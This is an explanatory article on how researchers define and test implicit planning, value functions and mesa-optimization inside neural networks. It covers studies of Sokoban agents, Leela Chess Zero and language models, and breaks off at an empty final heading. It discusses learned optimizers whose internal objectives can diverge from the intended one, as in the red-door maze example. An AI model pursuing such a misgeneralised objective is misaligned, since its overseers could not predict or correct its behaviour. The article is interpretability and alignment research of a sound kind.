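# Defining implicit planning, value functions and reward models in neural networks

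## Ngo's request and the concepts it rests on

Implicit planning, implicit value functions and implicit reward models are kinds of computation that a neural network may learn in training without anyone having coded them. The terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Engineers in that field often build a planner, a value function or a reward model as a separate component that is identifiable in the code. A network that learned only to pick moves, or only to predict text, has no such component. It may still do something equivalent with its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on a given input), but it is hard to define what counts as equivalent.

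In August 2022 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, called for a paper that defines implicit planning, value functions and reward models in machine-learning terms. The request is the fifth entry in his list *Some conceptual alignment research projects*. He hoped to ask people "does GPT-3 choose actions using an implicit value function?" and wanted the paper to give that question a rigorous meaning. (GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2020.) Ngo named one partial example of such a paper, a 2019 investigation by Arthur Guez and colleagues of agents that appeared to plan without a built-in planner. He wanted something similar but more relevant to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs at or above human level across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

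### A corridor with three squares

An agent is in a corridor with squares A, B and C in a row and an exit beyond C. It can step left or right. If it steps left from A, it hits a wall and stays at A. Every step gives a reward of −1. Going through the exit adds 10 and ends the episode.

The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it turns a situation into a choice of action. *Reward* is the score for what happens at a step: −1 for an ordinary step, and 9 for the step out of C through the exit (10 less the cost of the step). A *reward model* is a learned function that predicts those scores. The *value function* V gives the total future reward expected from a square, and the *Q-function* gives the same total after a particular first action:

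Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

Here r is the reward for taking action a in square s, and s′ is the square where the agent ends up. For an agent that always goes right, V(C) = 9, V(B) = −1 + 9 = 8 and V(A) = −1 + 8 = 7. Turning back at B gives Q(B, left) = −1 + 7 = 6, while going right gives Q(B, right) = 8, so an agent that picks the action with the highest Q goes right.

Value depends on the policy as well as the square. An agent that tosses a coin at every step needs 12 steps on average to get out from A, so its V(A) is 10 − 12 = −2, compared with 7 for the agent that always goes right. Anyone who talks about "the value function" inside a network therefore needs to specify whose future behaviour it predicts, and which reward.

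Choosing an action from rewards also takes more computation than choosing one from values. At A the reward is −1 whichever way the agent steps, so a reward model alone gives no reason to prefer the right. An agent that has only a reward model must look ahead and work out that three steps right add up to 7. An agent with a Q-function can skip this, because its Q-values already account for later rewards. An agent with neither can follow the rule "step right". All three behave identically in this corridor, so watching them there cannot tell them apart. But if we move the exit to the left of A and correct the first agent's model of the corridor, that agent turns round at once, while the other two keep walking right until someone retrains them.

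### Explicit and implicit

In AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, the planner is ordinary code that steps through possible continuations. The code uses a network trained to output a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's outcome from the current position. Planning and value are both *explicit*, because programmers wrote the planner and trained the value estimate as a separate output. Another network might receive a board position and return a move with no search code around it. Any planning or evaluation it does is *implicit*, carried out in its weights and activations.

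*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) drew this contrast, with AlphaZero as the explicit case. A revision of the paper adds PlaNet, an agent with three learned parts: an estimate of the current state, a transition model that predicts the next state, and a reward model. PlaNet proposes many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, adds up the predicted rewards and refines its proposals. Its planning and reward model are both explicit, but it has no learned value function.

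Many reinforcement-learning agents have an actor, which outputs actions, and a critic, which outputs value estimates that help to train the actor. The critic is an explicit value function, but that label can mislead because the actor may run without it once training ends. Language models can also write out explicit plans in words, but Ngo's question is about what happens inside the network as it produces each token (a word or piece of a word). For a language model, the token is the action and the policy is the probability it gives to each possible next token.

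### Ngo's provisional definitions

The August 2022 version of the paper distinguishes two ways a policy might choose actions. A policy *follows heuristics* when it maps situations to actions without representing their outcomes. It *pursues goals* when it represents possible outcomes and chooses among actions according to the values of those outcomes. In the corridor, an agent that applies the rule "step right" follows a heuristic, while an agent that works out the three-step route pursues a goal.

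The agent with the Q-function fits neither description well. It compares estimates of future reward, but it need not represent the exit. This complicates Ngo's question, because GPT-3 could conceivably use an implicit value function to choose tokens and still not pursue goals in his sense.

Ngo and colleagues guessed that GPT-3 may have learned to represent high-level outcomes, such as a coherent paragraph describing the rules of baseball, and may choose each token to help bring such an outcome about. They presented this as a possibility, without experimental evidence, and admitted that their definitions were imprecise. One gap is that the corridor example comes with a reward, whereas GPT-3 learned by predicting text, so anyone looking for a value function in GPT-3 must first define what its values measure.

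Two years on, the definitions had changed. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in the version of the paper that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR, dropped the pair of terms for a single one, "planning towards internally represented goals", with three conditions:

1. The policy has internal representations of high-level features of its environment that its behaviour could influence. These are the outcomes.
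2. It also represents predictions that link high-level actions, or plans, to the outcomes they would bring about.
3. It consistently uses both kinds of representation when it chooses, and picks actions that it expects to end in one of a favoured set of outcomes. That set is its goals.

This definition is an improvement in that someone with access to a network's activations could check its conditions one at a time, and the word "uses" in the third makes it clear that the representations must play a causal role. But the definition no longer requires values. A policy needs only a favoured set of outcomes, with no number attached to any of them. In an endnote, Ngo and colleagues explain that a stricter definition could require an internally represented value function, reward function or utility function, but that they did not adopt one because "it is hard to specify precisely what would qualify".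 The stricter definition is the one Ngo had requested in the list. Ngo and colleagues repeat the guess about GPT-3 and baseball in the next endnote, and call the extent to which existing policies plan implicitly an important open question.

### Mesa-optimizers, strict and loose

The same endnote says that the stricter version would be closer to an older concept. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an *optimizer* if it internally searches a space of possibilities, such as outputs, policies or plans, for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". It calls a network that becomes an optimizer through training a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word for "below", and the network's internal objective the *mesa-objective*. The word "explicitly" here could be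 confused with the distinction drawn above. It means that the objective is an identifiable part of the computation, which in a trained network could be encoded entirely in the weights and activations.

The definition depends on a system's internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle but runs no search itself; its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish the mesa-objective from the *behavioural objective*, which is the objective an ideal observer would infer from behaviour alone. Even a brick has a behavioural objective, since one can always write a function that scores 1 for what the brick does and 0 for anything else.

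Hubinger and colleagues illustrate why the difference matters with an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Pursuing "reach a door" or "reach something red" earns the same reward throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent would go to different places depending on which objective it pursued. If the network holds an objective internally, someone who could read it would know in advance which way the agent will go. Hubinger and colleagues assume that internal search is enough structure to expect coherent objectives, but acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for that.

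Later authors have used the term much more freely. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues studied small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Each input was a linear regression problem with ten example pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) that all fit one hidden linear rule, followed by a new x whose y the network had to predict. The rule changed with every input, so the network could not memorize it.

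One standard method for such a problem is gradient descent. It starts with a guessed rule W, measures the squared error on the examples, and shifts W a little in the direction that reduces the error. If W starts at zero, a single shift of size η over N examples yields this prediction for the new x:

ŷ = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

Each known answer is weighted in proportion to how closely its xᵢ resembles the new x. A transformer's attention layer also weights earlier items by their similarity to the current one and adds them up. The two calculations match exactly for a simplified "linear" layer, which leaves out the usual rescaling of the weights. When von Oswald and colleagues trained such a layer on the task, it reached the same error as one step of gradient descent. A network whose weights lay between the trained ones and their hand-built ones did equally well. They wrote that trained transformers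 "become mesa-optimizers", but expected results on such simple networks to explain only a limited part of how larger ones learn from context.

A year later, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) studied networks that predict the next element of a sequence. It gave its own definition of mesa-optimization, as a learned process that first constructs an internal learning objective and then solves it by optimization. In these networks, the early layers paired neighbouring elements of the sequence into a small training set, and deeper layers fitted a rule to those pairs and used it to predict the next element.

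The one-layer case retains very little of the 2019 concept of a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as search, which gives the label some justification, but the layer never computes the error it reduces or compares two candidates. It evaluates one formula, and the "objective" is a way of interpreting that formula. The objective also concerns fit to numbers already seen, whereas Ngo's definitions require outcomes that the policy could influence. Even so, the revision of Ngo's paper that discusses PlaNet cites the 2023 result as a discovery of internally represented objectives. "Mesa-optimizer" can therefore mean either a network that searches over plans or one that does least-squares regression. Researchers who apply the term to agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban mean roughly the first.

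### Reading information out and showing that it is used

Each of these definitions refers to what a network represents, and some also refer to what it uses. Researchers test what a network represents with a *probe*, a small model trained to read a given piece of information from the network's activations. They test what it uses with an *intervention*, which deletes, replaces or adds to activations to see whether behaviour changes as predicted. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that a successful probe does not by itself show that the network uses the information the probe reads.

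An appendix to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) demonstrates this with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three numbers i, j and k and computes three intermediate quantities: i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the second. For inputs 2, 3 and 4, the intermediate values are 5, 9 and 4. A probe on the first value recovers i + j perfectly, but replacing the 5 with 100 leaves the output at 9. The same paper reports a similar result in BERT, a much larger language model that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Probes detected the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location examined, but interventions showed it affecting the answer at only a few of them.

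The problem is worse for planning, because a network's future output is often predictable for reasons that don't involve planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, imagine a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens from its present activations, even though the model does no planning.

The corridor shows that value functions have the same problem. The values of A, B and C are 7, 8 and 9, which is the agent's position plus 6. The simplest possible probe can therefore read V without error from any network that encodes the agent's position, including the network that only ever steps right. In richer settings, a flexible probe can learn to compute the value itself from whatever the activations contain.

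Interventions avoid much of this problem. If an agent chooses by comparing values, changing its activations so that the left-hand square appears to be worth more should make it turn left. The same change should have no effect on the agent that follows "step right". *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) makes a similar comparison in language models completing rhyming couplets. At the line break, probes could read information about the coming rhyme in the largest models of three families. But replacing the activations at that position with those from a run with a different rhyme redirected the rhyme in only one of the models tested.

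Interventions can also fail, by removing too little or too much. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, describes experiments that removed a property such as part of speech from a model's activations and found that performance need not drop much, even when probes had read the property well. The model may never have used the property, or the removal may not have worked. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) cites evidence that models can sometimes recover information that an intervention should have erased. It also cites evidence that most of an intervention's effect can come from damage to other properties that are correlated with the target. In the corridor that damage is unavoidable, because value and position rise together. If an experimenter erases "value" from the agent's activations and the agent then performs worse, the cause may only be that it lost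 information about its position.

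## Implicit planning defined and tested in Sokoban agents

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which an agent pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and pushes a box by walking into it. It cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable even though the agent can keep moving. The levels in this research usually have four boxes, four targets and an 8 × 8 playing area.

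In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) to play Sokoban. Each of its three layers holds a list of 32 numbers for every square of the board. A *channel* consists of the numbers at one position in the list, taken across all squares. A layer updates the numbers at a square mainly from those at the same square and its immediate neighbours, and it carries its numbers over from one move to the next. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a *tick*.

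The DRC is a model-free agent. It learned from rewards of 10 for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target and −1 for pushing one off, with a small penalty for each step. Its code has an explicit critic but no planner.

### Planning as behaviour

Guez and colleagues took what they called a behaviourist approach to defining planning. In their view, a planning agent should generalize to new situations, learn from relatively little data and perform better when it has more time to compute. Many other definitions require an agent to use a model to consider possible future situations. Guez and colleagues thought it odd to exclude a network that had learned to imitate such a planner almost perfectly because of how it worked inside.

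The DRC did well on all of these. After a billion training steps it solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for I2A, an agent that simulates possible futures with a learned model. When Guez and colleagues trained it on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. For a smaller version, the gap was 33.5 points. The full-sized DRC also lost only 3.5% of its performance on levels with seven boxes, though it had trained on levels with four. To test whether extra thinking time helped, the researchers made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so that the network processed the same board repeatedly. This raised its success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%.

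However, a network could do all this without a plan. It could merely mark the squares from which a box can never reach a target, starting with the corners and spreading the marks a little further along the walls on each tick. The agent would then push boxes towards nearby targets and keep them off the marked squares. This method would work on new layouts and with extra boxes. It consists of a few local rules, so the network might not need much data to learn it. It would also improve with thinking time, because more ticks would mark more squares. But the network would never represent a sequence of future moves. The behavioural definition can therefore identify agents whose internals are worth examining, but it can't answer a question like Ngo's about how the network chooses.

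### Three conditions inside the network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own DRC agent to test whether its behaviour came from plans or from complicated heuristics. They define planning as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting under their influence. This is close to Ngo and colleagues' (2024) definition, but does not mention a favoured set of outcomes.

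To look for plans, Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict two things about each square. The first was whether the agent would step onto the square again and, if so, from which direction. The second was whether the agent would push a box off the square and, if so, which way. Each probe took as input only the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square, and its output was up, down, left, right or never. These probes did far better than probes given the raw board. Adding neighbouring squares to the input barely helped, which suggests that the network stores the information for each square at that square. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

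The arrows show where each box will go, but usually not which box will go first. Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict each of the agent's next ten actions, and these did only slightly better than probes given the raw board. So the agent does not appear to store a list of moves such as "left, left, up, right". If a plan must be a sequence of future actions, the arrows represent several parts of one but leave out some of their order.

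The evidence for evaluation comes mostly from changes in the arrows. In one level, the arrows first showed a box being pushed down a short corridor, which would have plugged the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Within a few ticks, they showed a longer route instead. In other levels, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target, and then the route for one of them changed. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the arrows changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows changed to follow the shortcut in some levels but not in others.

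The arrows also became more accurate with time. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps in each of 1,000 episodes, and over the 15 extra ticks this gave the network, the arrows came to match what the agent later did more closely. They also tested levels with one box and target at the mouth of a corridor and another box and target at the far end, where pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor. The agent solved at least half the levels without any extra thinking when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three thinking steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. One would expect this if a path grew back from the far end a few squares at a time, and the agent avoided the mistake only once the path had reached the entrance.

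Evaluation is still the least well supported of the three conditions here. The arrows show that bad routes disappear, but not that the network predicted where those routes would lead. A rule that deletes arrows beside certain arrangements of walls and boxes might produce much the same pattern.

The evidence that the plans influence behaviour is stronger. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then added vectors learned by their probes to the agent's activations, using the vector for "never" at squares on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. In the third layer, this made the agent take the long route in 98.8% of the walking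 levels and 80.6% of the box-pushing levels. Random vectors of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1%.

The box result is arguably more convincing, despite the lower percentage, because random vectors very rarely made the agent push a box the long way round. In the walking levels, success with random vectors varied widely from one set to the next (a standard deviation of 38 points), so almost any disturbance on the short path may sometimes be enough to divert the agent.

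### A plan without a search

In a December 2023 talk, Garriga-Alonso (2023), in *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, predicted what he would find in a Sokoban network: candidate plans, each with an evaluation of how well it served the objective, which probes could hopefully detect. He and his co-authors then separated the two halves of that prediction. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, define a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network *causally represents* its plan if some simple model m, such as a linear probe, can extract the plan from its current activations:

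aₖ ≈ m(zₜ, sₖ) for k > t

Here zₜ stands for the current activations, sₖ for a possible later state of the game and aₖ for the action the agent would take there. Changing zₜ must also change the later actions in the way that m predicts. *Search* further requires the network to generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the plan with the highest value. It may use heuristics or a partial model for the evaluation. A network that generated a single route and kept repairing it would have a causally represented plan but would not be searching.

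Taufeeque and colleagues found good evidence of a plan in their own DRC. A probe for box directions predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. They also intervened on difficult standard levels, whereas Bush and colleagues had used handmade ones. Changing the box direction that the probe read at a square changed the agent's action to match in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failures were pushes that would have made the level unsolvable. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. Interventions on the agent's own directions succeeded in only 7.1% of cases by the first measure and 20.7% by the second.

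Bush and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which edits to the agent's path worked best. The levels probably explain much of the difference. In the handmade walking levels, the agent chooses a path to the boxes without pushing anything. In ordinary levels, a box's route often determines where the agent must walk, so editing the agent's path alone has little effect.

The same study found an explanation for the benefit of thinking time. The trained agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward by 0.1. Most of these cycles begin in the first five steps of a level. The plan was unusually poor at the start of a cycle, when the probe's accuracy score was 51%, compared with 68% at the same point in levels without a cycle. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 outside cycles. When the researchers made the agent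 stand still for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. They also retrained the network with a "stand still" action that had a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller that penalty was, the more the agent stood still instead of walking in circles.

So training had apparently taught the agent to give itself more time to compute, and the forced pauses in the 2019 experiments added to that time. This supports the idea that the network improves its plan by repeated computation. The network could do this without representing that its plan is unfinished, and a probe for whether the agent was in a cycle performed poorly.

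Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not perform search. They saw the plan change from one route to another, but did not find two plans represented at once or any mechanism for comparing them. A probe for the value of each plan also failed. The number of thinking steps the DRC needed for a level correlated only weakly with the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm. None of this rules out search. The weak correlation only counts against a search for which the same levels are hard as for A*, and they acknowledged that the DRC might search with a different heuristic.

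### How the network builds a path

In the next study of the same network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that many represent moves directly, which made the probes largely unnecessary. A high activation in a "box right" channel at some square means that the agent will push a box right from that square when one is there. They classed 59 channels as *path channels*, which store the routes of boxes, the agent or both.

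Suppose a box must travel down and to the right across open floor to reach a target. It can go down first or right first, and the two routes are equally long. The network deals with this in several stages, which overlap in time:

1. **Starting the paths.** The first part of the network detects boxes and targets and activates path channels on the squares around them. This produces short stubs of path that lead away from the box and into the target.
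2. **Extending them.** Small grids of weights, called *kernels*, pass activation from each square to the next. Some extend a path forward from the box, and others extend it backward from the target. Separate kernels let a path turn by passing activation from, say, a "down" channel to a "right" channel. These have smaller weights, so a path tends to run straight until something stops it.
3. **Pruning.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The kernels that extend paths also carry these negative values back along a path that has hit an obstacle, and so erase it step by step.
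4. **Choosing.** Where the "down first" and "right first" routes leave the box, their channels suppress each other. The slightly stronger one weakens its rival until only one remains. The authors call this *winner-takes-all*.
5. **Acting.** Other channels copy the box's path, shifted by one square, to work out where the agent must stand to push. A final group picks out the next move.

Only channels for moves in roughly the next ten steps compete in this way. Other channels hold later moves, so the network can store a plan to push one box to the right across a square now and another box down from the same square later.

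Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of these stages by intervention. To test pruning, they used a large level in which the path from the target passed a junction, continued upwards, turned right and hit a wall. Negative activation spread back towards the junction, and the path then switched to the other branch and joined the path from the box. When the researchers forced the activations near the wall to be positive, the path did not switch and continued through the wall. They repeated the intervention in 512 levels, at moments when a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. It prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term channels, where negative values also have other functions.

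One experiment tested how the network chooses between routes, using a level with two equally good ones. Removing the connections between the "box down" and "box right" channels left both routes active. This is relevant to whether the network performs search, because it evidently holds two candidate plans at once before one suppresses the other. The 2024 study had tested for simultaneous plans and found none.

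In a broader test, the researchers erased channels' memory by setting each channel's carried-over value to zero at every step and letting the network recompute it from the current board. Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing so for the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a 41.3% drop, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

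The mechanism also implies a way to improve the network. On boards much larger than those in training, path activations fade before they reach the other end. The original network solved zig-zag levels only up to 15 × 15, but multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the paths by 1.2 let it solve them up to 25 × 25 without retraining.

### Whether this is search

Guez and colleagues define planning without reference to internal mechanism, so the question hardly arises under their definition. The pruning experiments fill the main gap in the evidence under Bush and colleagues' definition. They show that a route loses activation because the network has traced it into a wall, which is a simple way to evaluate a plan by its consequences. These experiments used a different trained network from the one Bush and colleagues studied. But the path-channel study found similar channels, extension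 kernels and winner-takes-all connections in four more DRC networks trained from different random starting points, so the mechanism is probably not unique to one network.

The 2024 definition of search is harder to apply. The DRC meets two of its three requirements, because it generates several partial plans and selects among them. The third requirement, evaluation, is difficult to judge because the network detects whether a route is blocked and whether it connects a box to a target, but does not seem to measure the route's length, even though every extra step reduces the reward.

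The network normally chooses short routes, but only because paths grow a few squares at a time and a short one tends to connect first. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by starting the network with two unfinished paths already in its activations, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each path lacked two squares, the network completed both and chose the longer one, which had arrived with the stronger activation. When the long path lacked three squares and the short path lacked two, the network chose the short one.

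Whether the DRC searches therefore depends on what "highest value" means. If it means the highest predicted reward, the network does not search, because nothing in this mechanism adds up the penalties along a route. The network does search if it only has to favour routes that connect and suppress routes that fail. The second reading seems better, since the 2024 definition explicitly allows heuristics and partial models, and ordinary search programs often use crude evaluations too. On that reading, the earlier negative finding no longer holds.

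The path-channel study makes the stronger claim that the DRC is a mesa-optimizer, partly because it interprets the path activations as something like a Q-function. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an internally represented objective as well as a search, so the evidence about paths is not enough to establish this claim.

The description of the network is also incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and they cannot explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another. Moving the agent's starting position by one square sometimes changes which plan it adopts, for no apparent reason. The DRC is also unusually well suited to this kind of analysis, because its activations are laid out like the board and Sokoban's rules are local. A network does not need memory between moves to have readable plans, since Bush and colleagues and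 the 2024 study both found them in a ResNet that starts afresh at every move and improves its plan from layer to layer. But the ResNet's activations also keep a separate place for each square of the board.

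## Look-ahead in chess and language transformers

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine built on a neural network. Like AlphaZero, it combines an explicit search with a network that has a policy output and a value output. The researchers below turned off the search and studied only the policy, which picks a move in a single pass. During training, Leela played against itself with the search on, and the policy learned to match the share of the search's visits that each move received. Unlike the DRC, which learned from rewards, Leela's policy therefore learned to predict the conclusions of an explicit planner.

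The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares much as a language model treats a token, so it keeps separate activations for each square, as the Sokoban networks do.

### The third move of a winning line

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, used puzzles with a single winning move. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4, which is the third move counting both players. To find positions where simple heuristics would probably fail, they kept only the puzzles that Leela solved and a smaller, weaker version of it did not, about 22,500 of 900,000.

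They guessed that Leela would store information about the rook's move on the square where the rook would land. To test this, they made a slightly altered version of each position, for example by removing a piece. They chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. Then they ran Leela on the original position and replaced its activations at one square, in one layer, with those from the altered position. This intervention is called *activation patching*. They measured its effect on the log odds of the correct move, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability Leela gives to that move.

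Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, which is enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the first move's target and the altered square leaves 61 squares in each puzzle. Patching the most influential of these reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

The route the information takes makes it less likely that the square h4 matters for some static reason, such as an open line leading to the king. Each layer has 24 *attention heads*, units that copy information between squares. One head in layer 12 often copies information from the third move's target to the first move's target, where the network needs it to score the first move. Setting the one number that controls this transfer to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 such numbers together had a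 much smaller effect. A probe also predicted the third move from the activations with 92% accuracy.

Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Their filtering increased the share of sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the square the first move had gone to in 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

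Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the mechanism also depends on the type of puzzle. The layer-12 head mattered most when the opponent captured on the first move's target square and the third move went to a different square. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head mattered much. In longer puzzles, patching the target square of the fifth move usually made the correct first move less likely. The seventh move seems to be near the limit of look-ahead, since a probe predicted its target square only slightly better from the trained network than from an untrained one.

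Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made Leela choose the other. This is the closest thing to evidence of search in Leela, because it suggests that both lines influence the decision. But the same switch would occur if a separate pattern detector supported each move and the intervention weakened one of them. Establishing search would also require showing that the network evaluates where each line leads.

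### Solutions that Leela finds and discards

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, asked which move Leela would choose if it stopped partway through its layers. They adapted the *logit lens*, switching off the contributions of all layers after a given one and passing the activations straight to the policy output. Play mostly improved with depth. In a tournament between the layers, the first had an Elo rating (the standard measure of chess strength) of 609, while the full network reached 2,268.

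In some puzzles, however, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. Using the filters from the 2024 study, Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 of these *forgotten puzzles* and 23,601 that the network solved. They counted a puzzle as forgotten only if Leela could finish the winning line once it was started, which meant giving more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves after the earlier ones had been played.

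Look-ahead works normally in these positions. The third move's target square again has an unusually large effect, and a probe reads the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Zeroing the same number in the layer-12 head again reduces the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In one forgotten puzzle, this lowered the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. In 63.4% of cases, the winning move still ranks first after the last attention step, with only one stage of processing left.

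The discarded moves have a common character. A sacrifice occurs in 87.3% of the winning lines, and in 68.3% of cases Leela plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. To measure it, they took scores for concepts such as king safety from an older version of the chess engine Stockfish. For each layer, they calculated how much its preferred moves would change a score c on average:

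Δc = Σ π(m) [c(after m) − c(now)]

Here π(m) is the probability that the layer assigns to move m. Early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent, while later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

The researchers then changed the activations in layer 13 so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This supports their explanation, but it may overstate how often caution alone caused the failures. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same change also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. The change evidently made the network bolder in general, and bold moves are often right in puzzles. In that set, it led to 519 new solutions and 129 new failures.

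Leela's policy learned to match the results of a search, so in principle that search could have favoured the quiet moves over the solutions. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles. It gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the training target would have favoured the solution. The network's own value output also rates the position after the correct move above the position after the policy's chosen move in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles.

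An agent that chose between the two moves by comparing those values would therefore have got nearly all of these puzzles right. But the comparison requires running the network again on each new position, and the policy uses only a single pass. The 97.0% figure shows that the policy's choices differ from those based on its explicit value function, but not that the two values were available during that pass and went unused.

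Forgotten puzzles also limit what one can conclude from interventions. Leela represents the winning continuation in these positions, and cutting that representation's influence makes the correct move less likely. The representation therefore affects the choice of move but does not determine it. Ngo and colleagues' (2024) definition requires a policy to use its predictions *consistently* when it chooses, and Leela's policy often fails to do so when the prediction favours a sacrifice.

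### Planning a word in advance

A language model has no board on which to store a route, so researchers have looked for tasks in which a later word constrains the words before it, such as writing a rhyming couplet. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

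They examined *features*, learned components of the activations that each tend to respond to one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", as Maar, Paperno and colleagues recount in *What's the Plan?* (2026). The change affected the whole phrase leading up to the rhyme as well as the last word. In a separate test on 25 poems, injecting the feature for a chosen word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. Jacopin points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) that the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

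Later studies have turned this into a definition with two parts. In Hanna and Ameisen's version, a model plans for a word if it has an internal representation of that word which

1. causes the model to produce the word at least two tokens later (*forward planning*), and
2. causes it to produce preceding words that suit the planned one (*backward planning*).

Their example of meeting the first condition but not the second is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and this may cause it to write "Austin" later, but it would have written "is" anyway. This definition is weaker than the ones used for Sokoban, since it requires only one future word, not a sequence of actions or an evaluation. A model that meets it has look-ahead, but not necessarily search.

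Hanna and Ameisen tested the definition on the Qwen-3 family of models with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", and a model can choose correctly between "a" and "an" only if it has some information about the noun. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is". They activated other features that promote "an", and the model wrote "an". When the researchers set features like these to zero, the model did worse on examples that needed "an". When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the features by five greatly improved its answers. Neither change had much effect on examples that needed "a", which is more common and probably serves as a default.

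There are two simpler explanations to rule out. The "accountant" features might promote "an" directly because the model stores the two words in similar ways. But when the researchers froze all the other features, so that only direct effects remained, the interventions had much less effect. Or the model might treat "an accountant" as one long word. That explanation is hard to believe for another task, in which the model had to write "is" or "are" before a number it had worked out by subtraction. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could often do the subtraction but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

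Only the 14B model chose "an" reliably. The 0.6B and 1.7B models always chose "a". The 4B and 8B models had planning features too, but far fewer were active when the models failed than when they succeeded.

### Why the results disagree

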